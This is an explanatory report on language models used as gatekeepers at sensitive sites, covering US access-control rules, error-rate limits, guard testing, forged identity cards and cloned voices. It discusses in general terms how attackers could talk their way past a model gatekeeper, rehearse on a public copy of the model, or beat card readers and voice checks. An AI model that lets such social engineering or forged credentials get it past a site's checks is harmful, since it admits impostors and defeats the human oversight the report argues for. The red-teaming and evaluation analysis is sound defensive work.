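# Language models as guards and gatekeepers of sensitive sites: how they fail and what human oversight they need

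## What a guard post does and where language models have entered it

A guard post is a staffed point at a gate or door where someone decides who may enter. A language model gatekeeper is a conversational AI system that takes over some or all of this work. It screens people who ask to enter and can recommend, grant or refuse entry. By 2026 several companies were selling conversational AI for gates, intercoms and security control rooms, mostly to freight yards, offices and gated communities. Military bases, nuclear plants and rooms that hold classified papers are a harder case, because admitting the wrong person even once can cause irreversible damage.

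How much authority a language model should have over such a door depends partly on the model and partly on what the guard post does.

### The steps at a controlled entrance

Suppose a contractor arrives at a site one evening to repair a cooling unit. She identifies herself by giving a name or presenting a badge, which the site has yet to verify. Authentication checks that she is who she says she is. Authorisation checks that she may go through this door at this time, since a contractor with a valid badge may not be allowed in after six o'clock. If both checks succeed, the lock releases and she goes in, ideally with nobody following her. The site records the time, the door and her name. If something goes wrong at any stage, the post has to call for help and somebody has to come.

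Machines have long done most of this. *Electronic Security Systems* (2013), a design manual in the US Department of Defense's Unified Facilities Criteria, describes the usual equipment. A physical access control system consists of the readers, database, controllers and locks that admit people to a building. It compares an identifier with a verified database and signals the lock to open if the two match. The identifier can be something a person has (a card), knows (a PIN) or is (a fingerprint). Small processors near the doors can keep controlling entry when the connection to the central computer fails. The system archives every attempt, successful or not, and alerts security staff to unauthorised ones.

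A credential device, in the manual's words, "only authenticates the credential", on the assumption that whoever holds a recognised card may enter. A thief can therefore get in with a stolen card, and anyone who has watched someone type a PIN can use it. Sites can reduce this risk by asking for two identifiers at once, which slows everyone down, or by matching a face or fingerprint to a stored template, which introduces other errors.

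A call for help must come early enough for responders to arrive before the intruder finishes. The same manual gives the example of an intruder who climbs a fence, crosses 600 feet of open ground, enters a building, breaks through a hardened inner door and then works inside for three minutes. The whole attempt takes about 8 minutes 39 seconds. If a sensor at the fence raises the alarm, guards who need five minutes to arrive will interrupt the attempt, but those who need eleven will be too late. If the first alarm comes only at the inner barrier, nearly six minutes in, even guards who need five minutes will not arrive in time.

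Admitting an impostor at the gate is worse than any of these cases because it removes both delay and detection. The doors open for the impostor, and an entry that the system has approved sets off no intrusion alarm.

### What a guard adds to a card reader

A card reader can only accept or reject a card, and many situations at a gate call for something else. A contractor's badge may have expired yesterday, or her name may be spelled differently on the list. A guard can call the person she came to see, ask her what she is there to repair, and notice if she cannot say. A guard can also notice a stranger standing too close behind her. The Unified Facilities Criteria manual rates turnstiles as easy to defeat. Where people following each other through a door is a serious concern, it suggests high-security vestibules or guard-controlled entrances.

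Staff in remote monitoring centres do similar work through cameras. According to TMA's *RAD Launches SARA, the AI-driven Speaking Autonomous Responsive Agent*, they review footage that analytics software has flagged, assess the situation, and decide whether to speak to the person on screen or to call the site's managers or the police. Robotic Assistance Devices (RAD) sells SARA, its AI agent, as a way to automate those tasks.

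Much of this work is conversation, which is why language models are candidates for the job when earlier software was not. Conversation is also the part of the job that fixed rules cover worst. If a card reader admits the wrong person, an investigator can usually find the bad record or the stolen card. But when a visitor explains why their badge has expired, the guard's judgement is the only safeguard at that moment, and a good liar can fool a human guard too.

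### Language models, agents and four levels of authority

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *LLMAC* (2026), a paper on using these models for access control, credits this training for their ability to follow instructions, reason about their input and produce answers that suit the context.

A language model produces those answers probabilistically, so it may give different answers to the same inputs, unlike a policy engine, which is conventional software that applies fixed access rules. *Say What You Mean* (2025), a paper on access control for connected devices, warns of hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis), logical inconsistencies, and small errors that lead to unintended access. It proposes keeping the model out of the final decision. The model turns a policy in ordinary language into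 formal rules, a further step compares those rules with an expert's description, and conventional software enforces them. A site could divide the work at a guarded door in the same way, though the paper covers only devices.

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to other software, so it can look up records, change settings or send commands as well as produce text. OpenAI (2026) describes its Presence product in roughly these terms, as agents that answer questions, use company systems, take approved actions and escalate. At a gate, the most important tool is the one that releases the lock.

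The same model can therefore hold very different amounts of power, depending on what its owner connects it to. Four levels cover the range:

1. Answering questions. The system gives information or directions, or connects the visitor to a person, and has no part in the decision.
2. Advising a guard. The system assesses a request or an alarm and recommends a response. The guard decides.
3. Acting after human confirmation. The system prepares a command or a change to the access records, which takes effect only when a person approves it.
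4. Acting alone. The system grants or refuses entry, and a human sees the case afterwards or only if the system passes it on.

### Where the products of 2025 and 2026 stand

Most systems that visitors can talk to only answer questions. Verkada (2026), a maker of security cameras and intercoms, announced a voice directory in February 2026. A visitor mentions a delivery or asks for the accounting department, and the intercom routes the call. If two tenants are named Mark, it asks for a surname. A companion feature translates live between the visitor and whoever answers. Verkada does not say that the AI can unlock doors. According to *AI-powered intercom system with voice recognition, smart identification, and automated responses*, by the software developer Fora Soft, commercial intercoms in 2026 offer spoken directories, captions, translation and transcripts, but opening a door by voice is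 "still a custom build". SecurityInfoWatch's *Talkaphone Introduces EZinfo Conversational AI for Emergency Communication Stations* (2026) describes Talkaphone's conversational AI for emergency call stations, which helps people find their way around transport hubs in several languages.

The nearest example of a system that advises a guard is RAD's SARA ASSIST. SecurityInformed reported its release in November 2025. It runs on a monitoring operator's console and handles verification, notification and documentation while the human staff keep watching the same video feeds.

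Acre Via is the clearest case of action after human confirmation. Acre Security opened a research preview on 31 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Acre Security launches Acre Via AI assistant for physical access control systems* (2026). An operator can ask Via in ordinary language how often people have been forcing doors open, or ask it to create a cardholder or change an access level. A human must explicitly confirm any change before it goes live. This confirmation matters more than approval to open a door once, because a new access level stays in the database and the card reader then admits its holder every day without using a language model.

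Acre Security's *Introducing Acre Intelligence* lists five levels of its own: assist, recommend, orchestrate, act with guardrails, and optimise. The first four correspond roughly to the four levels above, though "act with guardrails" means limited autonomy within set policies and under human oversight, not full autonomy. The same page presents Via as a helper for questions and reports, but the preview that SiliconANGLE described could already edit who has access, so the product was at a higher level than the page suggests.

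In December 2025, Brivo announced a mobile agent that lets an administrator lock down a whole site, or unlock doors, with a spoken or typed command (Brivo, 2025). Brivo says the agent executes voice commands immediately, but it also lists confirmation before execution as a safeguard against errors. Both statements may be true if confirming takes only a quick tap on the phone. A buyer would still want to know whether unlocking requires confirmation, because a misheard command could leave a door open.

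The people who talk to Via and Brivo's agent work for the site, while a gatekeeper talks to strangers, some of whom will be lying.

The freight industry has gone furthest in using AI to deal with strangers at the gate. Outpost, a US owner of truck terminals, developed a gate platform, which CCJ's *Gate automation saves fleets 70% operating costs* (2025) describes as fully automated. Cameras read number plates, trailer numbers and company logos, and software matches the driver's face to an identity document. An AI voice agent greets the driver, goes through the site's procedures and answers questions in the driver's own language. Outpost's chief technology officer, Greg Akselrod, told FleetOwner that drivers speak more clearly and slowly to an agent that sounds natural (*Outpost unveils new gate automation platform to improve efficiency*, 2025).

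The company says about 1 per cent of cases go to a person in a remote operating centre. In May 2026 the platform was processing more than 3 million gate events a year at more than 30 terminals and customer sites, according to FreightWaves' *Outpost launches second-generation gate kiosk that deploys in one day*. At that rate and volume, people would handle about 80 cases a day across the network.

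Even this does not show that a language model decides who gets in. The published accounts describe the platform as a whole. Fixed checks on plates and appointments may well open the gate, with the voice agent used only to keep the driver moving. Outpost also advertises clerks who can step in to verify seals, review damage and help drivers.

An unstaffed gate can work without a language model. At a yard gate Amazon described in 2023, scanners read the number plate, the driver receives instructions, and the gate opens. *AI unmanned gate access*, by Garcia, presents a newer product from the company 365agents. The driver texts a load number, and the software looks up the load, checks the driver's PIN and triggers the gate. Three wrong PINs raise a security alert, and an unknown load prompts a call to a dispatcher. 365agents sells this as AI, but a policy engine could do all of these checks.

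Two other vendors claim that the model itself can do more. Cams Biometrics' *How AI Agents Now Run Biometric Access Control Across Any Industry* claims that an agent such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude can grant and revoke door permissions without a human starting or finishing the task. SpiderDoor, which sells a voice agent to self-storage firms, lists gate access and gate code resets among the routine calls that such agents can handle for staff. If the agent issues the new code itself, the language model is in effect deciding who enters, and a caller who convinces it could get in, although what is at stake at a storage site is usually household goods such as furniture.

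### Other kinds of AI, and the sensitive sites

Vendors use the word "AI" for many products that contain no language model. Josh Dempsey, a sales executive at the security integrator Interface Systems, complains in SecurityInfoWatch's *When Access Control Gets a Brain* that most of the "AI" at recent trade shows was "analytics or machine learning dressed up as AI".

Face recognition compares an image with stored templates, and video analytics flags objects or movements in footage. Scylla sells face and vehicle recognition for military gates, and neither depends on a conversation with the person outside. *US military sites deploy drones for security as recruitment fluctuates* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes Skydio patrol drones that fly to an alert at a US base and stream video back, while human operators decide how to respond. All of these systems can fail, and face recognition lanes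 have their own record of failures, but nobody can talk their way past a face matcher. Their error rates are therefore poor evidence of how well or badly a language model would perform. The boundary between these systems and language models is also moving. *Security Will Be Agentic* (Lasky, 2026) presents the plans of Vikesh Khanna, co-founder of the video security company Ambient.ai, to take AI from generating alerts to reasoning about their context.

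The US military uses language models, including on a classified network, but the known uses are desk work. AFCEA, an association for military communications, lists coding, document disclosure and general office tasks as the promising uses, and names a platform, CENTGPT, built for the classified network SIPRNet. The Army uses its own workspace to draft press releases and reclassify personnel descriptions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon-wide platform, has since become the only approved one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

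Searches of the web, news and research papers in late 2026 found no documented case of a language model with sole authority over entry to a classified, nuclear or military site. One search was specifically about military gates, but none was specifically about nuclear or classified sites, so the result is weaker evidence for those. Operators of such sites also have good reason to keep their entry arrangements quiet, so a secret trial remains possible. Because there is no public record of how a language model performs in this role, the evidence has to come from related settings.

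### The case for deployment

The first argument for putting a language model at the gate is that it saves wages, and nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the replacement. Outpost puts the cost of staffing one gate at $25,000 a month or more and claims to cut operating costs by up to 70 per cent, which would save up to $210,000 a year on a $25,000-a-month gate. 365agents claims savings of $40,000 to $80,000 a year per gate. Even the higher of those figures is less than ten dollars an hour for a post staffed around the clock, so the two companies are presumably pricing different amounts of guarding. Steve Reinharz, RAD's chief executive, says in SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD announces AVA Gen 4 AI-Powered Access Control for HOAs* (2025) that he expects homeowner associations to buy the company's AVA gate system to reduce or even eliminate guard hours.

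Guards are also hard to find and keep. The Trucker repeats Outpost's claim that turnover among gate guards is between 100 and 300 per cent. The US Army has also had trouble recruiting. It missed its targets by 25 per cent in 2022 and 10 per cent in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, although recruitment rose again in fiscal 2025.

Outpost's Akselrod told CCJ that guards record gate data correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the platform recognises vehicles and trailers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. If those figures are right, the platform keeps much better records than guards do. But a system can record a number plate correctly and still admit an unauthorised driver. The figures don't measure the false acceptance rate, the share of unauthorised attempts that a system admits, which matters more at a sensitive site.

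The claim about languages is easier to accept. Verkada's intercom features cover ten languages, and The Trucker reports that Outpost's newer kiosks display live transcription in several. Few guards could cover as many. Verkada argues that language gaps cause delay and frustration at airports, hospitals and schools. At a guarded site they could also cause mistakes, because a guard cannot judge an answer they don't understand.

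Attention is another problem. Dempsey describes monitoring staff who triage constant alarms, many of them false, across dozens or hundreds of sites and burn out. His company's system went off 23,810 times at 29 retail locations. By the company's count, staged voice warnings resolved 96 per cent of those events without a live specialist, leaving around 950 for people to handle. The company sells the system, and its figure concerns people loitering outside shops, not people asking to come in. A count of resolved events also does not measure how many real threats the system dismissed.

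Only some of these benefits require giving the system control of the lock. Without it, the system can still translate, answer every caller patiently, and provide much of the help with alarms. But the large savings come from removing the guard, and a site that needs a guard to confirm each entry must still pay one. This creates commercial pressure to let the system act alone, which is also when a mistake does the most harm.

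Dempsey himself would reserve autonomous action for cases in which a mistake risks little and delay does a lot of harm. A freight yard comes fairly close, since trucks queue at the gate and each trailer has a known price. The door of a classified room is nearly the opposite case, and the rules there add their own requirements. The contractor with the expired badge can wait ten minutes while someone telephones her host, and that may be the only chance to find out if she is an impostor.

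## What the rules for classified rooms demand of an automatic door

US rules already allow a machine to open the door of a classified room if other safeguards are in place. Officials wrote these rules for card readers and keypads, not language models, but they show how far the government has been willing to trust an automatic door. Some of the rules also set a numerical limit on how often the machine may make a mistake.

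### A card, a code and a person inside

STIG Viewer's *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (2026) reproduces one item, V-245808, from the June 2026 edition of the Defense Department's Traditional Security Checklist, which inspectors use to check such doors. The item applies to vaults and to rooms where staff may leave classified material out instead of locking it in a safe. A high-security combination lock keeps the room shut at night. Staff can leave that lock open during the day, and the item governs how the site controls the door until they lock it again.

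The site can keep every entrance under visual control, meaning someone always watches it. The watcher can be an employee whose desk faces the door, a guard, or someone watching live camera images at a continuously staffed station. The door still needs a lock, but a plain card reader is enough.

If nobody watches the entrance, an automated entry control system (the checklist's term for a physical access control system) can control access instead. A card alone is then not enough, and the system must also require a PIN or a biometric such as a fingerprint. At least one person with the right clearance must also occupy the room throughout working hours. An automated system "alone may not be used to meet this standard". One sentence in the item would accept direct visual control from just outside the room in place of an occupant, but the inspectors' detailed checks do not repeat that alternative.

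Inspectors record a category I fault, the most serious kind, if the room has no cleared occupant, but only a category II fault if the system accepts a card without a PIN or biometric. The stated concern is an undetected breach, with little or no chance to call the response force. A person inside can still question an impostor after the system has let her in.

A companion item covers rooms that operate day and night. The December 2025 edition, in STIG Viewer's *Information Security (IS)*, lists five ways to control the door, one of which is a card reader with a PIN or biometric. A continuously staffed central station must monitor that system, and a cleared employee must be in the room at all times if it has no intrusion alarm. Under this item, it is a significant deficiency if the only employee watching the door sometimes leaves for a break. If the door also has a compliant card-and-PIN system,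 the reviewer would probably judge the room by that system instead.

These rules leave no obvious place for a language model as gatekeeper. A model that interviews visitors and releases the lock would fail the check, because conversation is not a card, a PIN or a biometric. A site that adds the card, the PIN and the cleared occupant would pass with or without the model. The model also can't replace the person watching the camera, because the companion item reserves that work for cleared guards or other cleared security professionals, and software does not hold a clearance. A model could still answer questions at the door or advise the person watching it, which are the two lowest of the four levels of authority.

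These items cover the door of the room, not the outer gate of the base, where other rules apply. They are stricter than a freight yard needs but less strict than the rules for intelligence material.

### The contractor at an intelligence facility

The US government keeps its most closely held intelligence in sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, which are specially accredited rooms or buildings. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) describes the "ideal access control" as a person at the entrance who has access to the same class of intelligence and recognizes people by sight. Where no one can watch the entrance continuously, an automated system must use two of three methods (card, PIN and biometric), and it may not be used to secure an unoccupied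 SCIF.

Several of the rules would make a language model awkward to use. Any button that releases the door remotely must be inside the SCIF, where the person pressing it can see who comes in. Equipment that runs access control software must be in the SCIF or in an area controlled at the secret level, so a model running in a vendor's ordinary cloud could not be part of that software. The system's administrators must have access to the intelligence inside.

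Suppose the contractor arrives at a SCIF to repair the cooling unit. She must show government-issued identification, and the visitor log records her organisation, the purpose of her visit and the person she has come to see. Staff verify her clearance, where possible in a government database. If they cannot verify it, she may enter only with an escort and may not see or discuss classified information. If she has no clearance, cleared staff must escort her and watch her the whole time she is inside. In either case, a convincing explanation of why she is there does not exempt her from the escort.

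### Where the one-in-ten-thousand limit went

The best-known error limits for automatic doors come from the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (NISPOM, 2006), which companies with classified contracts used to follow. Under paragraph 5-313, on automated access control, the manufacturer had to assure buyers in writing that the system met two limits in "normal operation of the equipment". The false acceptance rate, the chance of an unauthorised person gaining access, could be no more than 1 in 10,000. The false rejection rate, the chance of the system rejecting an authorised person, could be no more than 1 in 1,000.

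A federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, has since replaced the manual. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees these companies, confirms in its *NISPOM Rule FAQs* (2021) that some items from the manual changed or did not carry over. The error limits appear to be among the items dropped. As of 13 July 2026, the regulation's section on protecting classified material (eCFR, *Safeguarding classified information*) sets detailed standards for intrusion alarms but has no paragraph on automated entry systems and no error rate.

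The 2020 specifications for SCIFs keep both limits and still require manufacturers to certify them in writing, but they omit the words "normal operation."

The Defense Department's manual on classified information, DoDM 5200.01 Volume 3, is much more lenient. The Department of the Air Force reprints it with its own additions in *DoDM5200.01V3_AFMAN16-1404V3* (2022). The manual lets the heads of defence agencies approve standardised systems at three levels, and it counts the result after three attempts rather than one. This leniency is not new, since *Physical Security Standards*, an appendix to the manual's predecessor, gives much the same figures. *Clarification of Automated Entry Control System Minimum Requirements* (2013), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, made clear that a biometric is also optional.

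| Source | Kind of system | Unauthorised person admitted | Authorised person refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, NISPOM, since replaced | Automated access control | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| eCFR, section 117.15 | None specified | No figure | No figure |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Two of card, PIN and biometric | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
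| Department of the Air Force, level 1 | Card | Under 5% after three attempts | At most 5% after three attempts |
| Department of the Air Force, level 2 | Card and PIN | Under 1% after three attempts | At most 3% after three attempts |
| Department of the Air Force, level 3 | Card, PIN and biometric | Under 0.5% after three attempts | At most 3% after three attempts |
| STIG Viewer, item V-245808 | Card with PIN or biometric, plus an occupant | No figure | No figure |

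The rules differ widely. If attempts are independent, a 1 per cent chance of success over three attempts is about 1 in 300 per attempt, more than thirty times the SCIF limit. The SCIF limit may be tighter still, because the specification is unclear about whether 1 in 10,000 applies to each attempt or to all of a person's attempts together. The rates of wrongful refusal also differ. At a door that 200 authorised people use each day, 1 in 1,000 means one wrongful refusal in a working week, while 3 per cent means six a day.

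The manual's looser figures make more sense alongside its other safeguards. A secure room can tolerate a weaker reader when a cleared person is inside, because that person can also stop an impostor from reaching the documents. A site that wants to remove the people would need a reader, or a model, far better than the manual's minimum.

### What "normal operation" leaves out

A four-digit PIN shows what a limit of this kind measures. There are 10,000 possible codes, so if the code is random, a thief with a stolen card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it on the first try and a 3 in 10,000 chance with three different guesses. The manufacturer can calculate these odds by hand.

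The limit on an automatic door's error rate covers only people who use the equipment in the ordinary way and happen to present the wrong credentials. A thief who has watched the cardholder type the code gets in every time, and the error rate does not change. The rules deal separately with people who learn a code, borrow a badge or open the reader's casing. Keypads need shielding from onlookers, readers need tamper-resistant cases, and staff must change a PIN when they believe someone else knows it.

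With a language model, ordinary use and an attack are much harder to tell apart, because honest and lying visitors both talk to it in the normal way. Social engineering means using false identity, pressure or persuasion to get a person or an AI system to break a rule, and an attacker who tries it on a language model is using the system as its designers intended. A vendor could truthfully report that its gatekeeper refuses 9,999 of every 10,000 people who come to the wrong door by mistake, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from that figure about how well the gatekeeper stops a prepared attacker.

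### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt to get past a gatekeeper has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a gatekeeper wrongly admits impostors 1 per cent of the time, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. At 0.01 per cent, the limit for SCIFs, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. An attacker would need 69 attempts to have an even chance against the first gatekeeper and more than 6,900 against the second.

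Few people could try a real gate a hundred times, because guards would recognise them and a card system can lock out a card after a few wrong codes. But the same arithmetic applies to a hundred different people, or to one person who tries a hundred doors that use the same model. A limit on failed attempts also works only if the system can recognise a failed attempt. That is easy with a wrong PIN, but it is not obvious what should count as an attempt in a conversation. A visitor who tells a weak story, is politely refused and leaves may have been an attacker or a delivery driver with the wrong address.

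Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate or understate the risk. Two gatekeepers could each admit 1 per cent of impostors in a test for different reasons. One makes a random error in one conversation out of a hundred, whatever the visitor's story, so an attacker has to keep trying until an error occurs. The other is fooled every time by one story in a hundred and never by the rest. Repeating a failed story to it achieves nothing, but anyone who finds the one that works can use it every time and pass it on to others. A real language model probably has some of both faults, since its answers vary and some arguments work on it better than others.

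The attacker may not need to make her early attempts at the door. If the gatekeeper runs on a publicly available model, she can practise on her own copy, where no one counts failed attempts.

### How many tests would be enough

Before relying on a limit of 1 in 10,000, a site would want evidence that the system meets it, which takes a very large number of tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which requires about 3/*p* tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it means about 30,000 tests in which no impostor gets through. If one does get through, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total.

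By comparison, showing that a system meets the manual's level 2 limit would take only about 300 runs of three attempts each, all without a failure. A test of 100 conversations with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent.

A PIN doesn't need these tests, because the answer can be calculated from the number of possible codes. A maker of fingerprint readers can collect prints from 250 people and compare each person with every other, which yields more than 31,000 mismatched pairs, although pairs that share a person are not fully independent. Conversations offer no such shortcut, and 30,000 five-minute interviews with human actors would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour days. A second language model could play the visitor for far less money, but it would try only the approaches it can generate. And when the vendor updates the gatekeeper's model or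 rewrites its instructions, the old results no longer describe the system in use.

Even a perfect score on 30,000 tests would be weak evidence that the door could withstand a determined opponent. The calculation assumes that future attempts resemble the tests, but in an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence and looks for whatever the testers left out. If 29,000 of the tests involved someone giving a wrong name and none involved a forged message from the head of security, the result puts no limit on how often the forged message works. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise failure rate for attempts of that kind.

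Large test sets are still useful for catching a gatekeeper that is plainly too weak and for measuring how it treats ordinary visitors. Skilled testers who have time, knowledge of the system and permission to change their approach after each refusal provide better evidence of how it would handle an adaptive attacker. Their success rate will usually be much higher than a scripted test suggests, as later evidence on persuasion and prompt injection confirms. A manufacturer would also find it harder to certify that rate as a single figure, because it depends on who the testers were and how long they had.

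### How human guards do when someone tests them

Demanding an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from a machine may seem unfair if the guard it replaces does far worse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has repeatedly sent undercover staff to test guards at federal buildings.

In the most recent of these rounds, which GAO reported in 2024, investigators tried 27 times to carry a prohibited item (a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife) into 14 federal buildings. Contract guards missed the item in about half of the tests. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to nearly 70 per cent, even if the buildings were typical.

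Guards did worse in an earlier round of tests, reported in 2009. GAO investigators carried bomb components past the guards at all ten high-security federal buildings they tested.

Both of those rounds tested whether guards find objects. The oldest round, in 2000, is the closest to a gatekeeper's work. GAO investigators posed as law enforcement officers, with false badges and credentials, at 19 federal sites and two airports. They got into all 21, including CIA headquarters and the Pentagon. If those sites had been a random sample, the result would imply a true success rate of at least 87 per cent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The tests are good evidence that a confident stranger with a plausible badge can get past trained people. However, they took place before the attacks of September 2001 and the security changes that followed, so they are a poor guide to how the same entrances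 would perform now.

GAO's investigators were attacking the guards, while the old manual's limit of 1 in 10,000 for automatic doors applied to normal operation, so comparing the two does not show that machines are thousands of times better. In normal operation, a guard will also nearly always refuse someone who has no badge and no explanation. And a card reader fails every time when an attacker has a stolen card and the right PIN.

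The guards GAO tested also had a different task. They had to search bags or judge the credentials of people they had never met. The preferred method in the SCIF specification is recognition by a colleague who works in the same facility, and someone who has shared an office with forty people for two years is unlikely to mistake a stranger for one of them. GAO's results are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a guard who judges strangers, the job a language model would take over, than to doubt the cleared occupant whom the checklist requires.

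Human errors also vary more from guard to guard. One guard is tired and another is suspicious by nature, so a trick that works on one shift may fail on the next. Copies of one model at twenty doors are likely to share the same weakness. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore carry very different risks.

A fair comparison would send the same testers, with the same false papers and stories, to a human guard and a language model at the same kind of door. It would measure how many testers got past each, how many honest visitors each turned away, and how often each raised the alarm. It would also let the testers return the next day with a better story.

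## Establishing who is at the door

Before a US military base lets someone in without an escort, it must establish who they are, whether they are fit to enter and whether they have an acceptable reason to be there. According to GAO's *DOD Installations* (2019), a person is fit if their criminal history poses no risk, they face no pending charges and they are on no government terrorism list. At gates with a connected scanner, checking a military identity card establishes much of this quickly. The scanner's software searches federal databases, which a central service searches again every 24 hours for adverse information about each person. For visitors without an accepted card, staff establish the same things through a separate process.

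The contractor who has come to repair the cooling unit could tell a language model gatekeeper all of this in a minute, but the gatekeeper needs something to check her claims against.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What the system checks | Record behind it | How an impostor can beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic card | The chip holds a secret key | The issuer's certificate and list of cancelled cards | Steal the card, or relay signals from a genuine one |
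| PIN | The person knows a number | A stored code | Watch someone type it, or persuade them to share it |
| Face or fingerprint | A measurement is close enough to a template | A template from enrolment | Resemble the holder, copy the feature, or enrol under a false name |
| Document held to a camera | The image looks genuine | The issuer's standard design, and sometimes its database | Print a convincing fake |
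| Voice | The sound resembles an earlier recording | A recording from enrolment | Clone the voice |
| Spoken claim | Nothing, until someone looks it up | A visitor list, a work order or the host | Learn the right answers |

A cryptographic card can prove that it holds a secret key without revealing the key. The reader sends the card's chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the reader checks the signature with the matching public key, which the issuer has certified. Recording this exchange doesn't help an impostor, because the reader will send a different number next time. A forged card with a perfect copy of the printed face also fails the check, because it doesn't contain the private key.

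Many older access cards instead transmit the same number every time, so anyone who captures the number can copy the card. Even with good chips, an attacker can relay messages between the reader and a genuine card that is somewhere else, as Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra note in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity document fraud. A stolen card also answers the challenge correctly, which is why the rules for classified rooms add a PIN or a biometric.

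*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an older Defense Department design manual, points out that one advantage of PINs is that a keypad can accept a duress code. The code lets an employee secretly signal that someone is forcing them to open the door.

A language model that reads a badge through a camera can judge only the badge's appearance, which a forger can copy. Voices have the same weakness, because anyone who hears a voice can record it. The model estimates how genuine the image or sound seems, whereas a card reader tests for something that an impostor without the card does not have.

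That advantage disappears if the guard glances at the card and waves the driver through. In 2019, GAO found that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not monitor whether their bases were using the scanners they had installed.

### Forged cards in front of a camera

Das and colleagues tested how well general-purpose models detect fake identity cards. They printed 140 fakes with AI-edited text and faces and photographed each with four devices, which gave 560 images. They also used 136 images of genuine documents. On 1 June 2026 they asked each of four models, none specially trained for the task, whether each document was authentic and how confident it was in its answer.

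| Model | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents refused | Genuine documents refused if only 1% of forgeries may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 100% |

At their ordinary settings, the models accepted from a quarter to more than a third of the forged documents. A site could require more confidence before accepting a document, but to accept only 1 per cent of forgeries it would have to turn away most honest visitors. Even that rate is a hundred times the false acceptance rate that the rules for intelligence facilities allow in ordinary use.

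The exact percentages are uncertain. Each card was photographed four times, and photographs of the same card are not independent tests, so the effective sample is closer to 140 than to 560. GPT-5's true rate on such cards could plausibly be between about 30 and 45 per cent. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini also have identical results on the forgeries, down to the average confidence and its spread, which may be a copying error. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better. But the five specialised detectors in the same test did no better overall than the chatbots, so the problem is not limited to chatbots.

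Training a model on the kinds of card it will check helps a great deal. Das and colleagues describe a small model that other researchers trained on genuine Chilean and Mexican cards. Its equal error rate was 0.93 per cent on Chilean cards and 5.99 per cent on Mexican ones. This is the error rate at the setting where the model accepts fakes as often as it refuses genuine cards. The model's results on artificial passports from three European countries were unstable. A site could train a checker on its own badge, but contractors and visitors bring documents from many issuers.

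A guard who handles a document can check more than a camera can, by feeling the surface, tilting the card and putting it under an ultraviolet lamp. A fake shown only on a screen avoids these checks. In 2025 the North Korean group Kimsuky reportedly used generative AI to forge South Korean military identity cards, which it put in phishing emails to defence staff. An image good enough for an email might fail at a staffed gate, but it could pass at a site that asks visitors to upload their documents in advance.

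A language model is more useful for reading what a document says than for deciding whether it is genuine. It can copy the name and number so conventional software can look them up in the issuer's records. The lookup would catch an invented number but not a fake with a real person's details, and someone would still have to compare the face.

### Cloned voices

A visitor's voice is weak proof of identity for a gatekeeper, because people often mistake an AI clone for the real speaker. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings of 100 public figures and asked whether both came from the same person. Listeners said yes to 69 per cent of pairs of genuine recordings from different occasions, and to 59 per cent of pairs in which one recording was an AI clone of the speaker.

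When two recordings came from different people of the same sex and of similar age and accent, listeners still judged them to be the same person 26 per cent of the time. A guard with the same error rates would refuse nearly a third of genuine callers and accept about a quarter of similar-sounding strangers, even if nobody used a cloned voice. But the listeners mostly could not name the speaker, and a guard may know a colleague's voice much better.

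Familiarity is not a dependable defence either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies find people 60 to 80 per cent accurate at detecting clones, but that participants in one experiment correctly recognised a clone of a familiar professor only 37 per cent of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, in which listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time and could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, listeners did worse than guessing, often mistaking AI voices for human ones and vice versa.

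Automatic voice matching can also fail by accepting cloned voices. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a speaker verification model to a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate that the rules for intelligence facilities require. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available tools, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The model accepted 43 per cent of the clones from one tool, 56 per cent from another and 83 per cent from the third.

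This is the gap between normal operation and attack, measured on a single system. The paper's abstract refers to commercial systems, but the researchers tested a model they had trained themselves, so a commercial product might do better or worse.

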